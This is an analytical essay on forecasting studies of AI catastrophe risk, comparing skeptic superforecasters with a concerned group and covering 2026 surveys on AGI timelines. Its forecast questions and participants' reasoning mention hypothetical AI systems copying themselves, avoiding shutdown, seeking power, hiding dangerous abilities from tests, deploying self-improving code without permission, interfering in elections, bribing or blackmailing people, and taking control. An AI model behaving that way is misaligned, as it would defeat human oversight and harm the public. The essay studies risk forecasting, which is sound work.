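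Rounding causes the opposite problem. FRI's description of the data gives the example of Eve, a skeptic who put the chance of catastrophe at 3% and the chance of the event in a cyberattack question at 15%. Eve's estimate of catastrophe if the event happened was also 3%, so the value of information is exactly zero. Eve may have concluded that cyberattacks are not evidence about existential risk, or may have thought the right answer was 3.1% and rounded it down. Participants also changed their estimates of catastrophe during the study, so one person's answers on two cruxes may start from different estimates.

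McCaslin and colleagues instead asked eight forecasters, nearly all of them official superforecasters, how they would update if each event happened and if it didn't. This avoids guessing the second answer, but the two answers may not average out to the forecaster's current estimate. The task is also still difficult, and the researchers list low probabilities, distant deadlines, conditional questions and very little time among the study's limitations.

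The wording "conditional on this question resolving positively" can be read in two ways. It might mean that the event happens and everything else stays the same, in which case the forecaster is estimating the event's causal effect. Or it might mean that the forecaster learns in 2030 that the event has happened and considers everything this suggests about the world. Strict AI regulation, for example, could itself reduce the risk, but its passage could also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough to force governments to act. A forecaster could therefore support the regulation and still be more worried if it passed.

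Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants used the second reading, and the participants' written explanations support this. Xander, from the concerned group, said that a year of economic growth above 15% would lower their estimate to perhaps 25%, because humanity would have survived a year with extremely capable AI. The formula also requires the second reading, since value of information concerns what a person learns. But if a few participants used the first, some apparent disagreements about cruxes are only differences in how participants read the instructions. Under either reading, the forecasts are a poor guide to which policies participants thought would help.

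Another difficulty is that two people can read the same question and imagine different events. When asked about an AI resisting shutdown, a worried forecaster may picture a system holding out against powerful governments, while a skeptic may picture a trivial incident that technically meets the criteria. They will then give different conditional forecasts even if they would react the same way to any particular incident. James, a skeptic, gave this kind of reason for not being very alarmed by a positive result from METR, saying the models might have the abilities in a "Yes, but only barely" form. Wesley, from the concerned group, complained that his or her forecasts on another question were "essentially meaningless" because they depended so heavily on who was judging.

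More precise wording helps, but small changes in wording can greatly change what a question measures. Dai and colleagues compared two nearly identical cruxes for a prediction market on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by December 31. One was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the other was whether they would arrest and charge one. The market moved sharply when the police made two arrests. When charges followed four days later, traders had already absorbed most of the news, and the measured update was less than a fiftieth as large.

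Even with perfectly worded questions, half of each conditional forecast can't be tested. If METR finds dangerous abilities by 2030, the researchers can ask participants for new estimates and compare them with what they predicted in 2023. But the researchers can't observe what the participants would have estimated in 2030 if the tests had found nothing.

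## Which near-term questions would change skeptics' estimates

Participants in the 2023 study answered 36 questions with deadlines around 2030. Resolving even the best question should remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical skeptic and a typical member of the concerned group. But the answers show what each side would count as evidence of danger and how much that evidence would change their estimates.

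The table covers ten of the questions. Each cell gives the skeptics' median first and the concerned group's second.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens | Risk estimate if it does | Risk estimate if it doesn't | Percent of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 5% / 30% | 1% / 28% | 0.02% / 16.7% | 1.15% / 0.43% |
| Top superforecasters give at least a 90% chance that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% / 40% | 0.75% / 25% | 0.19% / 25% | 0.45% / 0% |
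| An AI changes or heavily influences a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.3% / 2% | 1% / 20% | 0.10% / 20.9% | 0.03% / 0.09% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 5% / 30% | 0.20% / 30% | 0.12% / 17.8% | 0.04% / 0.38% |
| METR or a similar project finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% / 25% | 1% / 25% | 0.10% / 22.8% | 0.90% / 1.35% |
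| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger | 0.25% / 5% | 1.3% / 17% | 0.10% / 23.4% | 0.01% / 0.22% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% / 20% | 0.10% / 6% | 0.10% / 32.4% | 0% / 2.43% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% / 11.5% | 0.20% / 40% | 0.12% / 18.9% | 0% / 2.04% |
| AI can reliably write 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 70% / 65% | 0.12% / 25% | 0.12% / 16% | 0% / 0.48% |
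| US economic growth averages 4% a year or more from 2023 | 10% / 25% | 0.10% / 25% | 0.10% / 25% | 0% / 0% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row often come from different people and do not average out the way one person's would. Participants spent about an hour on the METR and disaster questions and about ten minutes on each of the others.

### Whose opinions count

For both groups, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament, asked again in 2030, would put the risk at 5% or more, up from 0.38%. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would say that their estimates of the risk had halved. The five were Paul Christiano, Nate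 Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah.

The concerned group would learn something if superforecasters became more worried, though less than a fifth as much as if alignment researchers became less worried. The median skeptic would learn nothing from alignment researchers changing their minds. Gus, a skeptic, said these researchers seemed to think very differently and had not been convincing so far, so "it would in reality depend on why they are changing their mind".

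Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants planned simply to defer to their peers. More likely, participants expected people they trusted to change their minds only in response to good evidence, which would probably persuade the participants too. That is reasonable, but it makes the skeptics' top question a poor guide to what drives their low estimates, because skeptics can say they would follow other superforecasters to a higher estimate without saying what evidence would persuade any of them.

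Participants also contradicted themselves most on this question, and the researchers discarded four sets of forecasts on it, more than on any other. Someone at 0.1% can easily expect to move to 5% if the superforecasters do, without noticing that they can't consistently give that move more than a 2% chance.

The question about lethal technology also depended on the opinions of superforecasters, in this case the 20 most accurate. Many skeptics thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard, so learning that the means would probably exist would matter to them. The concerned group's median estimate was 25% either way, perhaps because many of its members already assumed that a sufficiently advanced AI would find a method.

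Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by median raw value of information, and the two groups' top fives share no questions. The skeptics' list continues with the election, the shutdown after power-seeking, and a new intergovernmental body on AI safety that includes the US and China. The concerned group's list continues with war between major powers, two versions of the METR question, and a theoretical solution to the alignment problem. The lists differ less when the questions are ranked by percent of maximum, which puts the METR question second for skeptics. Both groups would therefore learn something from the same test of dangerous abilities.

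### Milestones that count for little

Annual economic growth of 4% in the US would not change either group's median estimate. More than half of the participants in each group saw it as irrelevant to AI risk. Some saw no clear connection between growth and catastrophe, and others thought 4% would not be very surprising. One pointed out that the US economy had grown faster than that every year from 1997 to 2000.

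Five other questions had a median value of zero in both groups. They were about AI systems writing academic review articles and popular apps, a US requirement to test AI before release, a partisan split over whether AI is a priority, and two kinds of evidence for instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation.

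The result for instrumental convergence is odd because both groups considered the idea important to the case for AI risk, but the wording of the questions probably explains it. One question required only four peer-reviewed examples of AI models showing the behavior, which Ume, from the concerned group, thought would be "not very difficult to demonstrate". Gus had already reviewed a paper claiming to have found the behavior. The other question required 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists, anthropologists and complex systems researchers to agree with the hypothesis. By contrast, the METR question was about whether AI systems could get resources and avoid shutdown, and it was among the best in the study.

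The skeptics expected faster progress than the concerned group on some measures of AI ability. They were slightly more confident that AI would write long programs without bugs by 2030. They also gave a 20% chance that AI would solve one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics, while the concerned group gave 10%. But most skeptics said that neither achievement would change their estimates of catastrophe. Showing a skeptic that AI has become very good at programming or mathematics may therefore only confirm something the skeptic already accepts.

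The exceptions involve AI improving itself. All eight concerned participants who answered, and nine of the ten skeptics, would become more worried if an AI wrote better software for writing AI and deployed it without permission. Most participants would also become more worried if the computing power needed for the best performance in a major area of AI fell a hundredfold within a month. They doubted this could happen unless AI had found extraordinary ways to make itself more efficient. Even so, the skeptics' median estimate would rise to only 0.21% after the first event and 0.30% after the second.

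### Events that would alarm or reassure each group

Rosenberg and colleagues also identified the events that would alarm participants most by comparing the estimates they would hold after each event, regardless of how likely it was. For skeptics, these included the METR finding, an AI's interference in an election and the pair of disasters. Any of these would raise the median skeptic's estimate at least tenfold, to 1% or slightly more, but the median skeptic gave none of them more than a 1% chance of happening.

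Skeptics had argued that AI was unlikely to do serious harm by 2030 and that society would respond well to early signs of trouble. Two disasters caused by AI would count against both arguments. The first would kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage within three days. The second, no more than three years later, would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $10 billion of damage.

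Even after such events, the median skeptic would still put the risk at 1.3%, less than a tenth of the concerned group's 17%. One reason may be that the definition is so broad that two very expensive cyberattacks that killed nobody could meet it. Some skeptics may also have thought that a technology capable of killing 100,000 people was far from being able to kill everyone.

Members of the concerned group disagreed about what the disasters would mean. One would raise their estimate to 90%, and another would end up at 6%. A disaster could show that people were losing control of AI, but it could also frighten governments into acting while there was still time.

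The 1% figure for skeptics after a positive METR finding is uncertain because an appendix to the study gives 0.25% instead, and the researchers don't explain the difference. Individual skeptics' responses also varied a lot. Kim would raise their estimate from 0.02% to 5%, commenting that "An AGI virus is an incredibly scary thing", and Gus would go from 0.5% to 5%. Flint would go only from 1.1% to 1.3%, and two skeptics would not change their estimates.

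A slowdown in AI would lower skeptics' estimates. Their median estimate would drop to 0.05% if corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level, and to 0.09% if an international pause of at least six months were enforced. Many expected AI to become very powerful eventually, so a delay would make dangerous systems less likely to arrive before 2100.

Progress on alignment would most reassure the concerned group. Its median would fall to 2% if experts it chose agreed that someone had found a solution that should work in principle. It would fall to 8% if researchers built a capable language model that never described violence, whatever anyone typed, and had strong theoretical grounds for expecting this to hold. Ume explained that the second result would matter because building such a model would require a very advanced understanding of what happens inside language models.

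Both groups put the chance of a theoretical solution to alignment at 5%, but the skeptics' median estimate would stay at 0.10% if one appeared. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the concerned group trusts theoretical arguments and alignment experts more. That is probably right, but their statement that a solution would not change the skeptics' predictions "at all" is true only of the median, since seven of the ten skeptics who answered would become less worried, if only slightly.

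### Why the METR question narrows the gap

The eleven skeptics and eleven members of the concerned group form 121 possible pairs. For 49 of those pairs, either the ten-minute or the one-hour version of the METR question was expected to reduce disagreement the most. No other question came first for more than seven pairs. For the median pair, the two METR versions were expected to reduce disagreement by 5.7% and 5.4%.

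Most participants in both groups would become more worried if testers found the abilities and less worried if they didn't, so the two groups' estimates would generally move in the same direction. The gap is likely to narrow mainly because testers are more likely not to find the abilities, which would reassure the concerned group. Several more years of progress without these abilities would lower that group's median estimate from 25% to about 23%, while the skeptics' would stay near 0.1%.

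How much a question is expected to narrow a disagreement can depend heavily on the skeptic's forecast of the answer, as it does for Flint and Riley. Flint, a skeptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 1.1% and the chance of a positive finding at 1%. Riley, from the concerned group, put them at 30% and 55%. Riley would rise to 35% after a positive finding and fall to about 24% after a negative one. By the study's measure, the question is expected to remove 23% of their disagreement, more than four times the figure for the median pair. Almost all of that reduction comes from Flint's near-certainty that the testers will find nothing, which would bring Riley's estimate closer to Flint's. By Riley's forecasts, the gap should stay about the same on average.

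Three of the eleven members of the concerned group would become less worried after a positive finding. Ume's estimate would fall from 60% to 3%. Ume thought a dangerous AI with these abilities would probably be clever enough to hide them in a test, so an AI that revealed them was probably well aligned. For the same reason, Ume gave a positive finding only a 6% chance. Zoe would be slightly reassured because the finding would show that people were testing AI well.

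Some skeptics gave a positive finding a fairly high chance but did not think it would mean much. Blake gave it a 15% chance but would hardly change their estimate in response. Eve suspected "powerful incentives for safety organizations to conclude such a thing has technically occurred". If METR did announce the finding, some of the argument would probably shift to whether the tests were fair. Kim would be far more alarmed than Blake but gave the finding only a 0.1% chance. Kim's starting estimate was 0.02%, and given how much the finding would raise it, Kim could not consistently have given the finding more than a 0.4% chance.

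All the evidence available by 2030 could together produce a larger reduction than the roughly 5% from the best single question. The researchers did not ask what people would believe if several alarming events happened together. The separate figures cannot simply be added up, because an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown would probably also make some of the other events more likely.

### Why alignment researchers' opinions widen it

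Of the questions with deadlines around 2030, the one about alignment researchers would increase disagreement the most. It should widen the gap between the median pair by about 10%, which seems strange because the question is about people becoming less worried.

That pair is Riley and Claire, a skeptic whose own estimate was close to zero. Riley gave the researchers a 20% chance of halving their estimates. If they did, Riley's estimate would drop from 30% to 15%, and if they didn't, it would rise to about 34%. Claire gave the event a 1% chance and would not change her estimate either way. The researchers combined the two forecasts of the event into one of about 5%, so Riley would probably end up more worried, and the expected gap between the pair's estimates would grow from 30 to about 33 percentage points.

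As with the question about alignment researchers, the METR question mostly changes the concerned participant's estimate, and the skeptic is confident that the event won't happen. The concerned participant worries less if testers find no dangerous abilities, which narrows the disagreement, but worries more if alignment researchers don't become more hopeful, which widens it. Whether a question counts as convergent or divergent can therefore depend on which answer would reassure the concerned group, even when the skeptic learns nothing from it.

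Forecasts about regulation suggest that these labels can depend heavily on how likely each group thinks an event is. In the ten-minute version, participants considered whether the US would be implementing at least four of twelve policy ideas proposed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. Skeptics gave this a 15% chance and the concerned group 65%. Everyone in the concerned group who answered would be less worried if it happened. Because skeptics thought it unlikely, the question was strongly divergent, with an expected increase in disagreement of 7%.

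The one-hour version required five of the twelve ideas instead of four. The stricter requirement should have been less likely to be met, but the skeptics' median rose to 50% while the concerned group's fell to 36%, and the expected increase in disagreement disappeared. The METR result is more trustworthy because it held after the same change from a quick forecast to a longer one.

### Which rankings survive chance

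The researchers' resampling test supports the concerned group's leading cruxes. The question about alignment researchers scored higher than nearly every lower-ranked question in almost all the samples. The lower rankings were noisier. For example, the question about lethal technology had no value for the median member of the concerned group in the original data, but was about as informative as many others in the redrawn samples.

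Few of the skeptics' question rankings were robust. Even their top question, about superforecasters changing their minds, did not have a secure lead. The one-hour question about AI regulation ranked sixth, but it placed above the seventh-ranked question only about half the time.

Answers to several questions support the broader pattern that skeptics respond to demonstrated danger and largely ignore ordinary milestones. The evidence is too weak to conclude that they care more about election interference than about an AI that its developers have to shut down.

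### Cruxes from interviews with AI experts

In the institute's Conditional Trees study, McCaslin and colleagues looked for cruxes by interviewing 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events that would change that estimate and said how much each would change it. The events were usually a series of increasingly strong warning signs at three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. Each had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases given that an earlier one had happened. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

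The researchers used estimates from the study's eight forecasters to compare 13 of the interview questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular questions. Among questions with 2030 deadlines, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference. Among those with later deadlines, they were eleven times as informative, but that result could easily have been due to chance.

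The popular questions were fairly easy to beat, because people on forecasting sites mostly choose questions about events that interest them, and nobody had selected these as clues to extinction. The ninefold figure also comes from a filtered set of interview questions, so it is less informative about the typical idea an expert produced in an hour.

The most informative question, which scored 6.34% of the maximum, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. The second, at 3.55%, was whether AI systems would take away people's basic freedoms by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year or by preventing 5% of its citizens from voting in a national election. The best of the popular questions scored 0.28%.

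These scores are means, while the much lower 1.15% for the skeptics' best question in the 2023 study is a median, so they aren't directly comparable. One forecaster who expects to change their mind a lot can raise a mean considerably. The Conditional Trees forecasters also worked very quickly, sometimes spending no more than a minute on a question.

The two studies show the same broad pattern. Superforecasters in the Conditional Trees study preferred questions about concrete harm, while experts gave more weight to alignment. McCaslin and colleagues call this weak evidence because the samples were small. Most of the experts were also worried and most of the superforecasters were skeptical, so the preference for concrete harm could come from either skepticism or forecasting experience.

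The studies are also not independent, so it is unsurprising that they share some cruxes. The 2023 researchers considered ideas from the Conditional Trees interviews when they chose their own questions, and both sets include a question about developers having to disable an AI that seeks power.

The superforecasters' third most informative question was about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, although US economic growth had been uninformative in the 2023 study. Revenue from deep learning measures how useful AI has become more directly than growth, which can rise for many reasons. Skeptics may therefore be more open to economic evidence than the 2023 results suggest, provided it is clearly about AI.

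McCaslin and colleagues have put the extinction question and the four indicators that proved most informative on the forecasting site Metaculus. The public can forecast each indicator and say how its outcome would change their estimate of extinction.

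## Beliefs about long-run capability growth and its pace

The median skeptic in the 2023 study gave a 90% chance that someone would develop powerful AI by 2100, and the concerned group's median was 88%. The skeptics' low estimates of catastrophe therefore do not seem to come from expecting AI to stay weak. Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a standing panel of economists.

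The groups disagreed far more about when AI would be in charge. The researchers asked by what year, if ever, participants would agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and dominated humans at least as thoroughly as humans dominated other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among skeptics.

Three skeptics answered "never", which probably means they gave displacement less than a 50% chance of ever happening. With so few answers, 2450 is best read as "centuries from now". Someone who answered 2450 could still see a 5% chance of displacement by 2100, about forty times the median skeptic's estimate of catastrophe. To put the risk of catastrophe at only 0.12%, that person must also think humanity would probably survive AI being in charge. Some participants did not regard displacement as bad.

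### Between powerful AI and AI in charge

In their written rationales and in three follow-up calls, skeptics gave several reasons why powerful AI would not soon run the world. One was that AI able to do 95% of cognitive work would still leave a "long tail" of tasks that need people, and some of those tasks would be very important. They compared this with self-driving cars, which have taken much longer to handle rare situations than ordinary driving.

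Skeptics also expected physical skills to lag behind. Walking and handling objects are often harder for machines than tasks people consider intellectually demanding, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. An AI without good robots would struggle to gain control of physical resources. Ash, a skeptic, doubted that AI could cause extinction without "crazy advancement in robotics", having seen how hard it is to keep machines running.

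Not all skeptics expected slow progress in robotics, though. Flint, a skeptic, gave a 75% chance that by 2030 an AI system would be able to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. Yael, from the concerned group, gave 33%. Flint's estimate of catastrophe would stay at 1.1% whether or not this happened.

Some skeptics thought developers might run out of useful training data before AI could compete with humans at everything. Two said in the follow-up calls that they would change their views on AI progress if systems could learn from sensory data as humans do, because they expected only limited gains from training on more text.

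Skeptics also expected slow adoption. Blake argued that old technology persists because people underestimate how attached others are to it. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of cost, a coordinated decision or some other reason. The concerned group's median was 4%. This difference can't explain much of the gap in risk, because the groups' estimates of catastrophe differed by a factor of 167. Cases without wide deployment make up less than a quarter of the 90% chance skeptics gave to powerful AI being developed by 2100, so even if undeployed AI posed no danger, they would lower the risk by roughly a quarter at most.

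Skeptics seem to have expected powerful AI to change life less than the concerned group did, for better as well as for worse. Both groups forecast outcomes by 2100 for a world that deploys powerful AI. In one outcome, humanity survives with most of its population and people in the median country rate their lives above 8 out of 10, up from about 5.7 in 2020 to 2022. The concerned group gave this a 38% chance and skeptics 13.5%. Skeptics gave 25.5% to a future with scores between 4 and 8, compared with the concerned group's 10%.

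When the Forecasting Research Institute published the study, it listed the skeptics' long interval between powerful AI and displacement as a question for further research. Wesley, from the concerned group, had tried to resolve it in a call with Blake. The moderator asked whether Blake doubted that AI capable of causing extinction would arrive by 2100, or thought that such an AI would need much longer to kill everyone. Blake didn't rule out either. Blake objected mainly to the deadline, saying that predicting extinction before 2100 was like aiming at a tiny dot on a geological timescale, and that choosing a period about as long as a human life looked like bias.

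Most skeptics thought that people would probably develop powerful AI this century, and if the technology is dangerous, the danger plausibly begins around then. The objection would be strong if nothing distinguished this century from any other, but given this difference, Blake also needs to claim that the danger develops slowly.

### Whether AI would speed up its own development

The concerned group expected the interval to be short, mainly because AI would take over AI research. Kim, a skeptic, accepted that AI would help improve AI but did not think explosive growth would follow. Kim's reasoning was that books helped people write more books, and computer chips helped engineers design better chips, but neither led to runaway growth. Kim also doubted that a shortage of very clever people was holding research back, because the world has millions of them and AI companies could hire far more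 but don't because of the cost. If using AI to do research cost about as much as hiring a human researcher, Kim saw no reason to expect a sudden acceleration.

Xander, from the concerned group, replied that companies can't easily find and train good researchers, whereas they could copy an AI as soon as they had the computers to run it. Building a data center is also much quicker than raising a generation of scientists. Xander had spent a dollar or two using GPT-4 to write long programs and expected AI researchers to be similarly cheap.

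Dean, another skeptic, thought hardware would be the bottleneck. Data centers take years to build, and chipmakers probably could not increase production of the necessary chips even fivefold. An AI with only human abilities could not remove these limits overnight. Dean was 90% confident that OpenAI lacked the hardware to run millions of copies of GPT-4 continuously.

Kim and Xander disagreed less than they seemed to, since Kim acknowledged that it would be "a different story" if AI became more cost-effective than human researchers. Much of their dispute was about whether and when that would happen. Cheap AI labor is a weaker answer to Dean's objection, because more researchers do not immediately produce more chips. But his objection supports a delay of years, much less than the four centuries by which the skeptics' median date for displacement trailed the concerned group's.

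Forecasts for 2030 show the same disagreement about self-improvement. Pascal, from the concerned group, gave a 75% chance that by then an AI would write better software for writing AI and deploy it without being asked, while Ash gave 10%.

The concerned group also replied to two more of the skeptics' arguments. Gus, a skeptic, thought AI would need new conceptual breakthroughs, but Ume expected a clever combination of existing methods to be enough if computing power kept growing. On robotics, Quentin argued that an AI could do a great deal through computer systems alone, and could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it. But Quentin and Zoe named the difficulty of integrating AI into the economy as one of the skeptics' best arguments.

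### Severe outcomes over a thousand years

If the dispute is mostly about pace, the groups should agree more about outcomes over a longer period. At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues asked about six bad outcomes over the next thousand years. Three were extinction caused by human misuse of AI, by an AI's intention, or by accident. The fourth was a fall in population to below half its 2023 level. In the last two, people in the median country would rate their lives below 4 out of 10, either because humans used AI to do great harm or because AI lowered well-being without anyone directing it to.

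| At least one of the six outcomes occurs | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The totals come from a separate estimate of the chance that none of the outcomes would occur. Each figure is a median calculated on its own, which is why the skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to about 40% instead of 30%.

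The two groups gave similar total probabilities of something going badly wrong, but the concerned group expected it this century and skeptics mostly expected it later. The skeptics' median estimates are highest for the 22nd century and average about 2.4 percentage points a century after that, whereas Pascal had guessed that skeptics thought the risk was about the same in each century. The concerned group's estimates fall much faster, presumably because its members expected AI to be in charge by the middle of this century and the outcome to be largely settled soon afterwards.

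Individual skeptics made the same point about extinction. James said their view would be "substantially different" if the question were about the 22nd century or later. Blake reported giving a 4% chance of extinction by 2200 on another forecasting platform, but didn't say whether this was for AI alone. Blake put the chance of AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at no more than 0.2%.

However, the survey changed the outcome as well as the deadline, and the two changes had different effects:

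| | Skeptics | Concerned group | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 20 |
| Any of the six outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any of the six outcomes by 3023 | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |

The broader definition accounts for most of the fall in the ratio. By itself, it widens the gap in percentage points, so all of the narrowing in that gap comes from the longer deadline.

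The separate forecasts for 2100 help explain this. Skeptics' medians for the three outcomes that humanity survives add up to 7.5%, and the concerned group's add up to 8%. Skeptics were slightly more worried than the concerned group about people using AI to make life miserable, for example through a global surveillance state. Nearly all the disagreement about this century was over extinction, where the skeptics' medians add up to less than 0.1% and the concerned group's to about 15%.

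The researchers did not ask which of the six outcomes people expected after 2100. The skeptics' 30% could therefore consist mostly of surveillance states and other bad outcomes short of extinction, while much of the concerned group's 40% is extinction. The survey is good evidence that skeptics did not expect AI to be harmless in the long run, but weaker evidence that they expected the same catastrophe as the concerned group, only later.

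The two groups' estimates also differ more than the totals suggest. The median skeptic put the chance of avoiding all six outcomes at 70%, higher than at least three-quarters of the concerned group did.

### Economic growth above 15% a year

The groups' expectations about pace differ most clearly in their forecasts of economic growth. World output has recently grown by around 3% a year. The researchers asked whether it would exceed its previous annual record by more than 15% in any year up to 2070. The median skeptic gave this a 2% chance and the median member of the concerned group 43%. The highest forecast by a skeptic was 11.2%, below the concerned group's lowest forecast of 15%.

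Participants who thought rapid growth likely also tended to give high estimates of catastrophe, with a correlation of 0.72 across all 22. This is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because the researchers had chosen two groups far apart on risk, and any forecast on which those groups also differ will be correlated with risk.

When asked what such growth would mean, participants disagreed within each group:

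| Effect of rapid growth on the estimate of catastrophe | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 5 | 5 |
| Lower | 2 | 6 |
| No change | 4 | 0 |

Vincent, from the concerned group, thought that economically useful AI and AI capable of ending the world would have a lot in common. Growth above 15% would raise Vincent's estimate from about 30% to 60% but lower Stella's from about 10% to 1%. The question's terms excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so Stella reasoned that such growth would mean humanity had learned to control very capable systems. A catastrophe would then require, in Stella's view, that those methods fail on later systems and that the earlier systems be unable to devise better ones.

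The growth question was more informative to the concerned group than any of the other 36 questions, because so many members expected to change their minds substantially. The question's median value was 8.9% of the maximum for this group and 0.02% for skeptics. Flint saw no link between growth and extinction, and thought that extinction, if it came at all, would come from serious misalignment. Ash's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 0.5% after such growth, while Dean's would fall from 1% to 0.7%.

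Because of this split, expected growth is a poor proxy for expected danger. Some skeptics would move further from the concerned group if they became convinced that AI would transform the economy. Part of the split may also come from the detailed terms of the question, since Stella's argument depends on them and Vincent's does not.

### Timelines in 2026

Superforecasters and AI experts now expect very capable AI at about the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April–May 2026 survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. It defined this as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on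 at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

Experts and superforecasters both gave a median 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it did, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give about a 40% chance of such AI by 2050, half of the 80% chance that it arrives before 2100.

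The groups also had similar expectations of AI's importance in 2040. The institute used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which electricity is level 8, agriculture level 9 and the rise of humans level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, while superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%. Among people who had also answered the question in 2025, superforecasters raised their expected level by 0.39 and experts by 0.20, so the gap between the groups had narrowed.

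The two sides of the 2023 study have not necessarily converged. The institute did not choose this panel's experts for their concern about extinction, and the panel's superforecasters are not the eleven skeptics. The definition of general intelligence also leaves room for the skeptics' long tail, since it excludes physical work and up to 10% of the other tasks in each job. A technology can also matter as much as agriculture without causing deaths. About 70% of superforecasters and about 58% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the US over 20 years to be positive.

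Still, the survey makes it harder to attribute superforecasters' low risk estimates to a belief that human-level AI is far away. If they remain much less worried than experts, it must be because of what they expect such AI to do.

### Assuming the same level of capability

METR (2025) tested this more directly in a pilot survey with the institute. Eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress, and ten superforecasters, estimated the chance that progress would accelerate threefold, so that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, closing most of the gap between the groups.

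The experts and superforecasters still disagreed about AI's effects on society. The researchers asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median estimates were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates by similar proportions, so the gap remained.

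Part of the remaining disagreement may arise because the two groups were not always imagining the same AI. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, while superforecasters were split. But superforecasters also expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events even if general intelligence arrived. The exact figures are uncertain because there were 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The direction of the gap matches the 2022 tournament's follow-up, in which superforecasters who assumed general intelligence by 2070 still put the probability of extinction at a sixth of the experts' estimate.

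Economists also disagree about what capable AI would do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) attributes the differences between experts' forecasts mainly to their beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, and much less to their beliefs about the pace of progress. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the authors' figure that disagreement about capabilities accounts for only 5.2% of the variance. Even assuming extremely rapid progress by 2030, the economists forecast annual US growth of only 3.5% by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025. Someone can therefore expect very capable AI and still think growth of 15% very unlikely, as the skeptics did in 2023. However, these forecasts were about growth and jobs, and disagreement about extinction may not have the same main source.

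*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues instead that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. At a workshop that July, members of the two teams looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and found none. They set out their shared views that November in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk.

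The teams agree that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that do virtually everything at least as well as humans, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, automating one part of a job or a research project will leave some other part as the bottleneck. They also agree that if strong AGI arrived and people deployed it within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all.

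Despite this agreement, the two sides expect very different timelines. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI can develop only through feedback from use in the real world, which would limit its pace, and they expect humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. They accept that the early arrival of strong AGI would mean their view had failed, but think the view might still be useful if strong AGI arrived gradually. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed the statement gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, brought their forecasts forward in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026*.

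In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* team says its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about self-improvement. The team expects AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years and to become capable enough to overcome the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Dean in 2023, think that shortages of real-world data and other outside constraints would slow the process. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does start improving itself.

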